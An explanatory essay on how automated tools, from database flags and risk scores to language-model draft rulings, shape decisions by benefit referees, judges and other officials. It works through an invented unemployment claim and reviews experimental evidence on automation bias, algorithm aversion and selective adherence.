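# How automated systems change the decisions of human officials

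## How officials decide, and where machines enter

Governments decide enormous numbers of individual cases, such as who receives unemployment benefit, who may enter the country and whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Statutes usually assign each decision to an official, a person with legal power to decide a case for the state. Caseworkers, judges, immigration officers, police officers and the referees who hear benefit appeals are all officials. Many of them now begin a case with machine output, such as an earnings figure from a database, a warning that a file looks irregular, a risk score or a complete draft of the ruling. Here, "tool" means any automated system that gives an official such material, whether it runs on fixed rules, statistics or a language model (software that generates text). The official normally still makes the final decision, but lawyers, psychologists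 and public administrators have argued since the 2000s about how much that matters once the official has seen the machine's answer.

### One benefit claim, from evidence to appeal

An invented case shows what an official's decision involves. Ruth loses her warehouse job seven weeks into a thirteen-week quarter and claims unemployment benefit for the remaining six weeks. The agency pays fortnightly, and Ruth reports on each of her three forms that she earned nothing. Months later, the agency suspects that she was earning all along.

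The official starts with the evidence: Ruth's forms, payslips and bank statements, her employer's wage report, and the answers she and her employer give to questions. Evidence can be incomplete or wrong, so the official has to settle the primary facts from it, above all what Ruth earned in each fortnight. If the official finds that she earned $600 in the second fortnight, the next question is whether she concealed it. She may have misread the form or thought that late pay for earlier work did not count. No document records what she intended, so the official has to infer it from the other facts and her own account.

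The official applies the statute only after this. If it penalises "wilful misrepresentation", the official must decide whether Ruth's conduct fits those words. The official may also have some discretion, such as a power to waive part of the repayment because she has no savings. The official then writes reasons, and Ruth can appeal.

The conclusions about what Ruth earned and what she intended are findings of fact, which are official conclusions about what happened or is true, as distinct from the legal consequences. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Handbook for Measuring Unemployment Insurance Lower Authority Appeals Quality* (2011), which states use to grade their own appeal hearings, illustrates the distinction with a worker who missed work. The findings are that the worker was absent, had already received a warning and gave the employer no notice, while the judgment that such conduct counts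 as "misconduct connected with the work" is a conclusion of law. The Department expects a written decision to contain both, along with the issue, the reasoning, the outcome and the appeal rights, and to explain why the parties' main contentions succeeded or failed.

Errors in the findings carry over into the decision. If Ruth actually earned nothing in that fortnight, an official who carefully applies the statute to the $600 will still reach the wrong result, even though the ruling reads well.

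### Why the facts belong to a named person

Factfinding authority is the legal power to make findings that others must accept unless someone properly overturns them. Legislatures give it to identifiable people, partly because of what happens at a hearing. In the United States, a state must offer "a fair hearing, before an impartial tribunal" to receive federal money for running unemployment insurance. The U.S. Department of Labor has these hearings graded on 31 criteria and singles out five as the core of due process. Each side must be able to confront the other's witnesses and to cross-examine them, the hearing must keep to the issues in the notice, the hearing officer must be impartial, and the decision must contain the findings needed to support it. Most of these criteria presuppose a person who listens, can ask a follow-up question, and might change their mind because of the answer.

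*AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court to government lawyers, sets out the English position on accountability and reasons. Where a statute names a decision-maker, that person may not hand the decision to somebody else, because responsibility would go with it. Officials making decisions of a judicial kind must usually give reasons; the House of Lords once required a Home Secretary who was setting a prison tariff to show "how his mind is working". Courts are wary of reasons that an official composes after the decision. Lord Sales also values hearings, apart from any effect on accuracy, because the person affected has the experience of another human being listening. None of these points depends on people being better than machines at getting facts right, and the lecture credits automated systems with consistency across very large caseloads and with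 picking up patterns that people overlook.

Early findings of fact are hard to overturn. Ruth's first appeal may be a complete rehearing before a referee, but after that her chances of reopening the $600 shrink. In English judicial review, the court ordinarily hears no oral evidence and resolves disputes of fact only in exceptional cases. It examines whether the decision was lawful, fair and rational, not whether it was right on the merits. American courts reviewing an agency commonly ask whether substantial evidence supports a finding, which is easier to show than that the finding is correct. Judges hold back for practical reasons, since they did not see the witnesses and retrying every fact would be slow and expensive. But in doing so they assume that someone has already weighed the evidence properly.

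### Six places where a tool can enter

Suppose now that Ruth's employer reported only her total earnings for the quarter, $3,900, all of which she earned in the seven weeks before she lost her job. The agency's software spreads the total evenly over thirteen weeks and records $600 for each fortnight. That figure is wrong for all three fortnights in which she claimed benefit. The figure, or something based on it, could reach the official in six ways.

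| Point of entry | What the official sees | Part of the decision affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stored record | Earnings of $600 in the second fortnight | Primary facts |
| Flag | A notice that Ruth's forms conflict with the wage data | Which cases and facts get attention |
| Score | A "high" rating for likelihood of fraud | Inference about concealment |
| Recommendation | "Disqualify and recover the overpayment" | Legal classification and discretion |
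| Draft ruling | A finished decision with findings, reasons and outcome | Everything before the appeal |
| Mandatory form | A screen with boxes for "claimant error" and "fraud", and none for "wage figure wrong" | Any stage at which the official must enter an answer |

Governments have used tools at every one of these points. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron described benefit systems where caseworkers entered their conclusions about what a claimant had told them. The systems did not keep the details or the name of the worker who had assessed them, so an officer hearing the appeal had full legal power to reexamine the facts but no record of them.

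Flags often come from programs that match one database against another. The Federal Parent Locator Service, which searches for parents who owe child support, once identified the wrong man in a case about a $206,000 debt, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince a California district attorney's office of the mistake. Tens of thousands of "No Fly" matches reached the federal Terrorist Screening Center between 2003 and January 2006, and a second check found that more than half were misidentifications.

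Sales cites the UK Home Office's "visa streaming" tool as an example of scoring. It gave visa applications risk ratings that strongly influenced the outcome. Recommendations were already routine in American welfare offices when Citron wrote. Systems in Colorado, Texas, California and Florida proposed an eligibility decision and a benefit amount, and a caseworker finalised them. Florida also provides an example of a mandatory system. In 2005 its online application had no menu option for a relative claiming on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such claims. Caseworkers could not get round the omission because there was no other way to apply.

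More recently, machines have begun to draft rulings. Nevada's employment agency commissioned a $2.6 million Google tool that checks the material from an unemployment appeal hearing against state law and drafts a ruling for the referee to sign. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported the agency's estimates that a draft would take five minutes and human review another ten to thirty, compared with ten minutes to several hours without the tool. The contract required the tool to produce output that state workers judged correct nine times in ten. In trials on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and had failed to use all the documents, but the agency's director said these faults had been fixed. A later opinion column in The Nevada Independent, *Wrong answers, faster*, described the system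 as in use.

By the agency's figures, reviewing a draft ruling in a simple case could take a referee longer than writing the ruling unaided. State senator Skip Daly doubted the promised efficiency for roughly this reason. The large savings come in complicated cases, where half an hour of review replaces several hours of work, but only if the referee does not redo that work.

### Full and partial automation

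Citron called a system fully automated if it applied policy and produced a decision with no human intervention, as when a data match enrols children for free school lunches. She called the others mixed. In some mixed systems, a person becomes involved only after a complaint. For example, if a doctor billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, for twelve services where state policy generally covered ten, the software paid for ten. The doctor could then ask an official to consider exceptional circumstances. In Sales's more recent terms, a human may be "in the loop" of each decision, "over the loop" as a supervisor who takes no part in individual cases, or out of the loop.

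The question of the official's judgement arises under partial automation, in which a person must still sign or issue the decision. The signature reveals little about how much judgement the official used. A referee who spends an afternoon with the hearing record takes the same formal step as one who glances at the last line of the draft, though the second is rubber-stamping, that is, approving a tool's output without independently checking it. An override, a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, leaves some evidence of the official's judgement, but agreement looks the same whether or not the official thought about the case.

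### Citron's warning

Citron argued in 2008 that computers in American agencies had gone from helping officials to being the primary decision-makers, and that full and mixed automation differed less in practice than in theory. Her main example was Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, even though caseworkers reviewed and finalised its output. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 per cent. Her explanation was automation bias, the tendency to rely on a tool's output more than its reliability and the other evidence justify.

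Citron expected hearing officers to show automation bias too. An officer who is neutral between human witnesses may still favour the computer, and the legal rules against biased judges do not cover this because they apply to personal connections and financial stakes. In her example, a sixty-year-old Colorado woman loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal rules class her as homeless, which can increase her food stamps. The caseworker chooses her living situation from a list and must also enter whether she is a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy called for. The system does not class her as homeless, and the caseworker adopts the result. On appeal, nobody can tell whether the caseworker misunderstood the stay with the sister or a programmer coded the rule wrongly. Citron proposed training hearing officers about automation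 bias and making them explain in detail any reliance on a computer's decision.

Her evidence that human review failed is strong, but her evidence about why it failed is weaker. The psychological research she drew on studied people operating automated systems, in aviation among other fields, so her claim that hearing officers would defer to computers was a prediction. One detail from Colorado even counts against deference as the cause. While the programmers delayed their repairs, caseworkers who knew the system was wrong and had no proper means of correcting it typed in fictitious data to get around its errors. Officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds.

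A later paper, *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021), made a broader charge. It argued that legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can use discretion, and that an agency that automates may give up both. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' home assessments of disabled residents with an algorithm. The algorithm reduced one amputee's care on the ground that he had no "foot problems", and agency officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked.

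### Three claims to keep apart

The worry contains three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

The psychological claim is that officials check machines too little. If it is right, officials who see the false $600 will accept it more often than the rest of Ruth's file warrants. Evidence that officials ignore their tools, or follow them mainly when the tools are correct, would count against the claim.

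A different claim is that tools change an official's decision environment, meaning the options, defaults, forms, time, targets, supervision and blame within which the official decides. These changes affect what even a very sceptical official can decide in practice. Colorado's fictitious data fit this claim far better than they fit automation bias.

The institutional claim is that factfinding authority moves to the machine, in practice if not in law. A tool's output has digital authority when institutions treat it as the finding and expect others to disprove it. *Computer Says No* (Weggemans, 2025), a Leiden doctoral thesis, uses "digital authority" for something closer to personal obedience, as when people do what a computer tells them while believing it is wrong. One of its examples is a cyclist who followed his phone into an Amsterdam motorway tunnel, although he remembered thinking that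 the red signs forbade it. Institutional digital authority does not require such obedience. Even if Ruth's referee privately doubts the $600, the agency may still insist that Ruth produce payslips for weeks when she had no job.

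## Automation bias and how it differs from justified trust

Automation bias refers only to unjustified reliance on machines. Agencies buy tools partly so that officials can check less, and a caseworker who recalculated every figure in a wage database would decide very few claims. Anyone who says officials check too little therefore needs a standard for how much they should check.

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. Research in the 1980s described cockpit crews who used automation as a shortcut in making decisions. In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote the definition still widely used, which describes people letting a machine's cues replace "vigilant information seeking and processing" (Kazim and Tomlinson 2023, *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*). People with this bias look at the machine's answer when they should be looking at the evidence.

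### Errors of omission and commission

Mosier and Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. Suppose a claimant works for cash and the employer files no wage report, so the agency's matching software finds no conflict. The bank statements in the file show a deposit every second Friday, but the caseworker sees no flag and pays the claim.

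A person makes a commission error by acting on the tool's output when it is wrong. A referee does this by adopting the false $600 when the file also contains a letter from Ruth's employer showing that her last day of work was before the fortnight in question. Ruth will probably appeal, so this error may come to light, but nobody appeals when the error is a payment that the agency should have refused.

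An official can also make mistakes with accurate output. Kazim and Tomlinson give the example of an official who receives one correct and relevant piece of information from a system and treats it as the whole case. They also mention officials who use a recommendation meant for one kind of decision to make another.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias, a difference that matters for blame. The paper calls the bias weak, and compares it to negligence, if the referee never opens the employer's letter. It calls the bias strong if the referee reads the letter and adopts the $600 anyway, because the referee has then deferred to the machine over evidence already in view. Both forms require that contradicting evidence was available. A referee who accepts a false figure when no available evidence contradicts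 it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

The same philosophers do not count an error as automation bias if the person's workload left no reasonable chance to check. This separates the official's psychology from their working conditions, though the line is hard to draw in a real office. In their 2010 review, a standard reference in the field, Parasuraman and Manzey count workload and time pressure among the factors that worsen automation bias.

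### Related terms

Several other terms describe behaviour that resembles automation bias and sometimes accompanies it.

| Term | What the official does | An example from Ruth's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Monitors the tool too little, whether or not an error follows | The referee no longer opens wage reports, because the figures have always matched |
| Anchoring | Starts from a number and adjusts too little, whoever supplied it | The evidence points to no earnings, and the referee settles on $300 |
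| Selective adherence | Follows the tool more readily when it fits an existing belief or stereotype | The referee accepts a "high" fraud score for Ruth but doubts the same score for a retired accountant |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejects advice that would be acceptable from a person, or that comes from a tool known to be more accurate | The referee ignores a correct flag because last month's flag was wrong |
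| Rubber-stamping | Approves the output unchecked | The referee signs the draft ruling with the file unopened |

Complacency does no visible harm until the tool fails. The term "rubber-stamping" describes an official's conduct without specifying the motive. For example, a referee with forty rulings due by Friday may sign a draft despite having a low opinion of the software that produced it. Selective adherence can look like automation bias in one file and algorithm aversion in the next, so an average over many files may hide it.

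A colleague's guess can anchor a person's judgment just as a machine's advice can. Some researchers therefore give people identical advice and label it as coming from an algorithm or from a person. This design shows whether people favour machines over human advisers, but not whether they rely on machines too much, because they might rely too much on both.

### A test, and the fraud flag

To tell bias from reasonable trust, one can ask whether a person who knew the tool's error rate and weighed the other evidence would rely on it this much. The answer often differs from intuition, as an invented fraud flag shows. Suppose that 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, and that the software flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 claims:

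| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flagged claims, or about 25 per cent, are fraudulent. There are so many honest claimants that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than there are frauds. The software sorts 9,470 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so the agency could truthfully advertise it as right about 95 per cent of the time, even though roughly three-quarters of the people it flags are honest.

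The flag raises the probability of fraud from 2 per cent to 25 per cent, which is a good reason to open the file and ask the claimant some questions. Ignoring it would waste useful information, but an official who treated it as a finding of fraud would penalise 490 honest people to catch 160 dishonest ones.

Suppose that half of the honest flagged claimants could supply a certain document, but only a tenth of the fraudulent ones could. Then 245 honest people and 16 fraudsters would hand it in, and the probability of fraud for someone who did so would be 16 in 261, or about 6 per cent.

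Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives the same result in fewer steps. The odds of fraud start at 2 to 98. Fraudulent claims are sixteen times as likely to be flagged as honest ones (80 per cent against 5), so the flag raises the odds to 32 to 98. The document then cuts them by a factor of five, to 6.4 to 98. An official who has read the document and still thinks fraud probable is giving the flag far too much weight.

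The calculation assumes that the document contains new information. A printout from the same wage database that triggered the flag would add none. The official also needs to know the three rates, which is possible only if somebody has investigated a sample of claims, including unflagged ones.

Relying on the absence of a flag can also be justified. Only 40 of the 9,350 unflagged claims are fraudulent, fewer than one in 200, so an official can sensibly pay an unflagged claim unless the file contains something odd, such as those fortnightly deposits in the bank statements.

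### When following the tool is right

When a tool is more accurate than the official using it, the test favours following the tool. Suppose an immigration officer and a face-matching program both judge whether travellers match their passport photographs. The officer is right 80 per cent of the time, the program is right 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 travellers, they will disagree on about 230, and the program will be right on about 190 of those.

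An officer who always follows the software gets 950 cases right, and one who overrides it in a random half of their disagreements gets 875. An officer who decides alone looks the most independent but gets only 800 right, and so harms the most travellers. Overriding the software makes sense only if the officer can tell in which disagreements it is wrong, for example because a traveller has a hospital letter about recent facial surgery that the software had no access to.

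The officer who always follows the software will still make 50 mistakes, but a mistake is evidence of bias only if other information contradicted the software. Counting how often people followed incorrect advice from a machine therefore does not establish automation bias. An experiment has to give them other evidence that makes the right answer clear.

### The flight-simulator experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick ran such an experiment and published it in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the design and results. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this group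 that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The flights contained 100 events that called for attention. The aid gave a correct prompt for 88 of them, stayed silent for six and gave a wrong instruction for six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the six silent events, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The experimenters counted any response as noticing, even a wrong one, so a miss means the student did nothing. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, although their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

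Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presented these figures as a warning about cockpit design but left out that the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the students without it. Those with the aid gave roughly eleven more correct responses where it worked and roughly six fewer where it failed. Similarly, a tool could raise an agency's average accuracy while exposing some claimants to errors that an unaided official would hardly ever have made.

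The students had no pilot training and no passengers, but professionals behaved similarly. Aviation Today described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system reported a nonexistent engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, yet they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In an earlier simulation from 1992, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters complied, compared with a quarter of those who used a paper checklist.

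Unlike these pilots and students, officials have no gauge that is always accurate. Ruth's payslips could be forgeries, and her employer could have misremembered the date. The experiment shows that people can follow a machine against evidence they know to be better. A referee's evidence is seldom so clearly better, so the 65 per cent figure does not apply to appeals.

### Why people stop checking

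One explanation, proposed by Parasuraman and Manzey, is that automation bias arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. For example, a referee may have a full list of hearings and a wage database that is usually right. The database's figure looks settled, so the referee spends the available time on unanswered questions, such as what Ruth intended. As the figures keep turning out to be right, the referee learns that skipping the check does no harm. A false figure looks like all the others, so nothing prompts the referee to check it.

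Trust also affects how much people rely on automated aids. In experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), which Kazim and Tomlinson summarise, participants expected an automated aid to be reliable before using it. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. When the experimenters explained why the aid might err, trust and reliance recovered, even where its performance did not justify them. An agency that adds explanations to its fraud scores could therefore increase reliance on them without making the scores more accurate.

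Parasuraman and Manzey traced automation bias to excessive trust, whereas Skitka and Mosier attributed it mainly to a wish to save mental effort. The simulator data give some support to the effort explanation. Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions even though they underrated it, guessing that it was about 82 per cent reliable when it was 94 per cent reliable. Trust still played some part, because students who thought the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer errors of both kinds.

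Jovchevski and colleagues report findings that may reconcile the two explanations. In early work by Skitka's group, a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted whether people followed the computer when the contradicting information was in plain view. When people had to look for that information, attention and effort mattered more. By that reasoning, a referee who disregards a letter lying on top of Ruth's file probably trusts the database too much, while one who never reaches page 140 may be saving effort.

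Instructions to check an automated aid do little to reduce automation bias. Skitka describes an experiment with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner made no difference to the number of errors, and neither did showing the word "verify" on the display or telling students that they must verify everything. Teaching students about automation bias lowered the number of wrong instructions they followed from an average of 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but it did not help them notice events that the aid had missed.

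The evidence that workload causes automation bias is mixed. Kazim and Tomlinson conclude from the literature that people under heavy mental load may over-rely on a system even when they have little trust in it, and that too light a load can have a similar effect because people stop applying themselves. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns about medication errors, found that neither more complex tasks nor interruptions changed the number of automation-bias errors. Participants still missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert, and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

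The difficulty of checking a machine's answer may matter more to automation bias than the number of tasks a person has. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed earlier studies and found the bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis where the machine's answer was complicated to verify. They also warned that few studies had tested the effect statistically against a control group. In a later prescribing experiment by Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi, participants spent less time looking at the information they needed for checking when they had the software. When the software was wrong, less time spent looking was associated with more errors.

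Government tools vary a great deal in how easily an official can check their output. A referee can compare a wage figure with a payslip in a minute. Checking a "high" fraud score may mean finding out which facts went into it and how the software weighed them, and the referee may have no way to do that. To check a draft ruling properly, the referee has to know the hearing record about as well as someone writing the ruling from scratch.

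### Why a better tool can leave more errors uncaught

The number of errors an official misses depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often the official fails to check its output. A better tool is wrong less often, but officials tend to check it less. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one tool is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, and officials, who have learned to expect this, check 95 per cent of its output. If checking always exposes an error, they miss five. A better tool is wrong in only ten cases out of 1,000, but officials have almost never seen it fail and check only 10 per cent of its output, so they miss nine. If they checked half of its output, they would miss five, the same number as with the first tool. Officials miss more errors with a better tool only when the share of output they leave unchecked grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

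The pattern of a tool's errors matters as well as their number. People are regularly reminded to check a tool that fails unpredictably in all sorts of cases. When a tool is right for months at a time, they lose that reminder and get little practice in recognising errors.

Errors in government software often affect one type of case, because the same rule produces them each time. For example, spreading a quarter's wages evenly over thirteen weeks gives the right weekly figure for people with steady jobs but the wrong one for anyone who stopped work partway through. A referee who mostly sees steady earners will conclude from experience that the figures are sound, which is true of the caseload as a whole but not of the claimants who stopped work mid-quarter.

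### Medicine and language models

By 2012 the evidence extended well beyond aviation. That year Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on healthcare, and concluded that the bias was "a fairly robust and generic effect" across the fields they covered. Kazim and Tomlinson, who quote this conclusion, also cite the review as showing that automated support often improves decisions overall, as it did in the flight simulator. Tests on government officials came later, and their results are more mixed.

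In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the product credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

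These figures show how strongly a trusted suggestion can influence a professional, but not how often this happens in a hospital, because the experimenters wrote the suggestions themselves and made many of them wrong. Experience does not always protect people. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

There is less research on current AI. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and described research on modern AI in the workplace as limited. Language models might make automation bias worse because they write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

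There is evidence that automation bias persists with language models, whether or not their fluency adds to it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. The effect seems to vary with the setting. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) cites work that found it especially strong in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and where the screen encourages people to accept the output by default. Benefit fraud is rare in the invented example above, and evidence of a claimant's intent is nearly always ambiguous.

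The same paper describes a study in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even in cases where it had led them from a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. So a referee's sincere belief that a draft ruling is sound may be poor evidence that the referee has checked it.

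## Experiments on officials and professionals who receive machine advice

Most of the evidence that people check machines too little comes from aviation and medicine. Experiments on people who decide about jobs, loans and lawsuits are newer, and in some of the best known, participants mostly relied on their own judgment. The meaning of such a result depends on what the experiment compared.

### The teacher's contract

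Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, reported three Dutch experiments. Participants acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three teachers finishing a trial year. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores had proved 95 per cent accurate. The scenario was based on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite her good record.

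The three teachers had scores of 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher with the 4 never had the worst written assessment. Participants who dismissed her had therefore relied on the score even though another teacher had a worse written assessment. The researchers expected this to happen more often when the score came from an algorithm.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
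|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens were a sensible choice for the first two studies because Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents. The differences in those studies were small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants, who came from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies, were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants.

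This is good evidence that the word "algorithm" does not by itself make people defer, but it does not rule out a modest preference for machines. When the researchers pooled the first two studies, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.77 to 1.48. If 10.5 per cent of people follow a consultant, that range corresponds to between about 8 and 15 per cent following an algorithm.

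The results also do not show that participants relied on the score the right amount. If they deferred too much to both algorithms and consultants, the two columns would still match. The teachers were fictional, so there was no correct answer about which of them deserved to lose their job, and participants did not know how often the personnel officer was right. Someone who took the 95 per cent figure literally could argue that the nine in ten who overruled the score gave it too little weight.

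### Selective adherence and the childcare benefits scandal

Study 2 also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, and for the others she had a typically Dutch name. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6 per cent the one with the Dutch name.

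The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. The difference is statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which the researchers planned because they predicted the direction, but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). It also comes mostly from the people who received human advice. With consultants' scores, dismissals rose from 6.2 per cent for the Dutch name to 12.9 per cent for the Moroccan one, while with algorithmic scores they rose only from 10.6 to 11.6 per cent. The algorithm group alone therefore provides hardly any evidence of selective adherence. But the gap between the two increases could be due to chance, so the study does not show that algorithms reduce discrimination.

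Among civil servants in study 3, the pattern reversed. They dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name less often (5.0 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authorities had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to select benefit claims for staff to check by hand. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a few weeks before the civil servants received the survey.

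The scandal probably explains their distrust of the algorithm. Asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of all participants named the scandal. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The reversal in the effect of the teacher's name is harder to explain. The researchers favour the explanation that the scandal made civil servants more careful about discrimination, but acknowledge that participants may have wanted to look unprejudiced, particularly since the invitation came from a panel with links to the government. No civil servants took the survey before the scandal, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

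The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations had discriminated. The scandal therefore shows that human checks can fail to correct a discriminatory tool. But we cannot tell from it how much the flags changed the officials' decisions, because nobody knows how they would have treated the same families without the flags.

### Advice that people mostly ignored

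The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, has described one of its experiments in two ways that seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab's project note *Fair decision-making* (2024) said that participants "largely ignored AI advice". Its later note, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), said that participants were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the AI was programmed to be fair. The full results, in Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), are consistent with both descriptions.

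The researchers recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 hiring and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, knowing the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, or if the person they lent to had repaid more. A third of them received no advice. The others saw grades from an AI that either used gender and nationality (the "generic" AI) or left them out (the "fair" AI), and were told in the instructions which kind it was.

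Even when the AI's grades for two applicants were as far apart as possible, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time. Chance alone would give 50 per cent, which suggests that they largely ignored the AI. The rate was about the same for the fair and the generic AI, and participants did not rate the fair AI as fairer than the generic one.

Lenders and hiring professionals earned less when they ignored the AI's advice. Lenders with the generic AI got back 109.8 points on average and would have got 119.8 if they had always followed it. Hiring professionals picked people who solved 59.9 sums on average, while the AI's picks solved 64.8. Those without advice did no better than if they had picked at random.

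A shorter paper by the same team, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They did rely on the AI less than would have benefited them. It is less clear whether they were averse to algorithms in particular, because no group received the same advice from a person. Participants also complained in interviews that they had no feedback on results, so they could not have discovered that the AI chose better than they did. The AI's advantage may also have been unusually large, because the researchers had trained it on the same applicants it later graded.

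The advice had little influence on any single choice, but it changed whom participants chose overall. Participants without advice tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI, which favoured men, led male participants to favour men instead. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians.

Advice that reviewers mostly ignore can still put one group at a disadvantage. Suppose a hiring tool changes only five in every hundred choices between a man and a woman, but always in the man's favour. Over 1,000 such choices, women lose 50 jobs they would otherwise have got. Random errors would partly cancel out between the two groups, but errors that always favour men add up, even when reviewers are sceptical of every recommendation.

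German participants still preferred Germans when they used the fair AI. Participants' stated preferences about gender and nationality generally predicted their choices about as well with either AI as without one. The thirteen professionals interviewed said they put their employer's interests first and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### Cadets and enemy aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) counted errors directly in an aircraft-identification task. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were no older than 25 and had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.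 The researchers randomised whether the suggestion was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. In the five easier rounds, the picture contained everything needed for a correct answer.

When the AI was wrong in an easy round, members of the public switched to its answer an estimated 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex and other differences. The paper also gives lower figures of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent, which are shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the AI was right and this error was impossible.

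Some of the public's switching may have been sensible, since people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, members of the public identified only 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. However, practice scores do not explain the whole gap between the groups, because a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for those scores.

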